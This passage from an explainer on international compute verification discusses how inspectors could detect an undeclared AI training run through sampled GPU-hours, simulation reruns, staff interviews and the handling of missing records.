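They also describe two versions of compute accounting that use sensors. One estimates operations from power draw, which gives the loose limit that Kimpson and colleagues measured. The other checks whether each hour's physical signature matches the declared work. This requires sensors that were in place at the time and, as Kimpson and colleagues found, clean recordings of that work.

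An operator with three clusters could hide a third of a run in the unexplained hours at each. Baker and colleagues suggest allowing for this with a margin, such as checking each part against half the real limit. The 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations left unexplained here are also below half the AI Act's threshold.

Wiring could also rule out a large training run. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group and outside links just fast enough for text. Chips wired this way can serve customers, but they can't efficiently train one big model together. If the operator had split its 12,288 serving chips into 96 such groups, and there were evidence that the wiring was in place for the whole sixty days, the inspector would have far fewer hours to verify.

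### Thirty random draws

An inspector cannot check 23.6 million GPU-hours one by one, so the inspector picks 30 at random and checks the job that each belongs to. Sampling by GPU-hour makes larger jobs more likely to be checked, as in the reports that Dean and Larsen propose. If 10 percent of the hours belong to false jobs, the sample has a 96 percent chance of including at least one of them.

Sampling jobs from the list with equal probability would work badly. Suppose the list has 40,000 entries, and a hidden run accounts for 12 of them but a tenth of the hours. A random sample of 30 entries would include at least one of the 12 less than 1 percent of the time. The operator also has to give the inspector a hash of the complete list before the draw, or it could edit the entries that were selected.

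Finding a false job in the sample is only half the task, because the check also has to recognize it. If s is the false share of the hours, r the chance that the check recognizes a false job and n the number of draws, then:

chance of catching the operator = 1 − (1 − s × r)ⁿ

With s at 10 percent and 30 draws, a check that detects half of the false jobs has a 79 percent chance of catching the operator, and one that detects a fifth has a 45 percent chance. The formula also assumes that the check's errors are independent. If one disguise gets past the check every time, more draws won't help.

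Repeating the check on the same job doesn't necessarily help either. *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (2026) tested ways to verify chains of AI steps whose results vary from run to run. A single tolerance, loose enough for the noisiest step, accepted differences of up to 0.608, though honest reruns typically differed by only 0.088. Even when the tolerance was set separately for each execution, extra reruns barely changed detection. In one set of tests, three, four and five reruns detected 19, 20 and 19 of 29 cases. An inspector who reruns customers' queries should therefore put more effort into setting the tolerance than into extra reruns.

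If a check wrongly rejects 2 percent of honestly reported jobs, a sample of 30 such jobs has a 45 percent chance of producing at least one failure. Both sides should therefore agree beforehand that one failed check leads to a closer look at that job and a second sample.

The number of draws needed also depends on how large a run the rule is meant to catch. A hidden run of 10²⁵ operations would take up about 24 percent of the hours in this case, and 30 draws would miss it about 3 times in 10,000. A run of 10²⁴ would take up 2.4 percent, and 30 draws would miss it almost half the time. Reducing that chance to 5 percent would take about 125 draws. These figures assume that the check recognizes every false job drawn.

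### Rerunning a weather forecast

Some of the draws will be weather simulations. Baker and colleagues point out that an inspector can check a physics simulation in much the same way as a training run, by starting from one saved state and recalculating the next. For programs that work through a long list, such as candidate drugs, the inspector reruns a random sample of items. Some work doesn't need rerunning because its output is proof that the computation was done. Cryptocurrency mining is the best-known example.

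Suppose the operator says it produced four forecasts a day, each using all 4,096 weather chips for six hours. That makes 240 forecasts of 24,576 GPU-hours each, which accounts for all 5.9 million GPU-hours. If each forecast simulated ten days of weather in 50 slightly different versions, one simulated hour of one version took about two GPU-hours. The inspector could rerun thirty of these simulated hours using about 60 GPU-hours.

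The segments have to be short because small rounding differences grow quickly in a weather simulation. If a rerun matches the saved state, the simulation is real, and timing the rerun shows how much chip time it needed. A rerun that took half a GPU-hour instead of two would leave three-quarters of the weather time, or 4.4 million hours, unexplained.

The inspector should measure simulation work in chip-hours. Counting operations works poorly because simulations often use higher-precision numbers than AI does. Kimpson and colleagues list an A100's peak speed as 19.5 trillion operations a second for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic and 312 trillion for the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI. A weather model could therefore keep a chip busy for an hour while doing a small fraction of the operations that training would.

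As with training, a match doesn't show when the work was done. An operator could simulate the weather of those sixty days afterward, on other chips, and present the files as the original forecasts. The forecasting agency can rule this out if it received each forecast before the weather happened. Weather files are seldom secret, so the agency could hand them over, and the inspector could check them without the confidential facilities that an AI model would require.

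### Asking the people who were there

Interviews are among the few checks that need no preparation. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programs to be effective, citing the long record of both in other fields. Baker and colleagues are less sure, because interviews work only if the people involved can't all lie convincingly.

One argument for interviews is that large AI projects involve many people. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, not counting Microsoft's staff, and Meta named 529 for Llama 3. If each person had a 99 percent chance of keeping a secret, independently of the rest, a project of 50 people would keep it about 60 percent of the time and one of 300 people about 5 percent. But an operator planning a violation would pick loyal people and tell each as little as possible. AI agents also now do much of the work that used to require engineers, so a secret project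 may need far fewer people than GPT-4 did.

If a known cluster was used for undeclared work, the people who might know about it include the researchers on the secret project, the engineers whose legitimate project had to change to hide it, the officials who ordered it, and the staff who manage the cluster. The cluster staff are probably the best people to interview first, because they handled the reassignment but had less reason to know the cover story in detail.

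The inspector should ask staff about things that nobody writes in a log. A technician can say which team complained when a cooling pump failed on day 23. Someone on the weather team should remember which forecast came out late and who was angry about it. The inspector should interview them separately, soon after the question first comes up, and without showing them the records. Honest people will disagree about dates, so small contradictions mean little. It is more worrying if several people give the same answer in the same words.

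Baker and colleagues propose several protections for both sides:

- Staff visit an office that the inspector secures, and every visit lasts the same time, so that the operator can't tell who reported something.
- The two sides agree on the questions in advance, which keeps the inspector from fishing for trade secrets.
- An employee can read the parts of the declaration that concern their own work on a supervised computer whose screen neither side can see, and then say whether those parts are true.

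The inspector also has to confirm the identity of the person being interviewed. Avellar and Grunewald note that in the Super Micro case, one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm during an inspection. They recommend collecting names and credentials beforehand and checking them on arrival. Baker and colleagues would also check an employee's publications and social media, and whether the person knows what someone in that job should know.

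Engineers' silence or denials are weak evidence where talking is dangerous. An engineer whose government ordered the training may fear prison, so inspectors would probably hear identical denials under any of the four explanations.

### When records are missing

Suppose the job history has no records for days 21 to 35, and the operator blames a failed disk. The cluster could supply 5.9 million GPU-hours in those fifteen days, slightly more than a hidden run of 10²⁵ operations would need. Because of this gap, the inspector cannot clear the operator on the job history.

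Whether the gap is also evidence of guilt depends on its likelihood ratio, like any other finding. The following figures are again invented, and the inspector starts out 30 percent sure that the chips were training a forbidden model:

| Missing record | Chance it is missing if the operator is honest | Chance if the chips trained a forbidden model | Suspicion afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telemetry that expired under a 15-day default | 70 percent | 80 percent | 33 percent |
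| Job history that the operator had a duty to keep | 2 percent | 30 percent | 87 percent |

A missing record is therefore much stronger evidence against an operator who had a duty to keep it, because honest operators seldom lose such records. The evidence would be stronger still if somebody deleted the record after the inspector's question, or if the gap covered only the disputed chips. A disk supplier's replacement receipt from day 35 would weaken it.

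One could reasonably argue for going further and treating every gap in the records as a violation, because a guilty operator will lose any record that would be more damaging to show. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors may presume a violation when a state refuses to cooperate, and that an agreement could make the refusal itself an offense.

But losing a disk is different from refusing to hand over records. Disks fail in honest companies too, and with hundreds of inspections a year, a rule that treated gaps as proof of guilt would condemn some of those companies, especially small operators with one administrator and no backup. It would also tempt staff to fill gaps with made-up entries, as workers did at Sellafield.

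A fairer rule would treat the lost records and the use of the chips as separate questions. Losing a required record would breach the record-keeping rules and carry a fixed penalty. The hours it covered would count as unverified, but the operator could still account for them with other evidence for days 21 to 35, such as customers' invoices, forecasts that the agency received, or reruns of saved work. In this case, two weeks of invoices would probably be enough. A guilty operator would gain nothing by destroying the job history, because it would still have to explain the hours.

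Baker and colleagues set out increasingly harsh steps to take if the hours stay unexplained. The inspector first asks for clarification, perhaps through a standing commission of experts from both sides, then investigates the site or team more closely. The next steps are more intrusive checks, which might include reading the operator's code, then a temporary shutdown of some or all of the chips, and finally partial penalties. *How to Catch a GPU* treats switching off the hardware, and continuously checking that it stays off, as the fallback wherever verification can't give assurance. A shutdown reliably stops a violation in progress, but this dispute is about the past sixty days, and if the operator did train a forbidden model, it has had time to copy it elsewhere.
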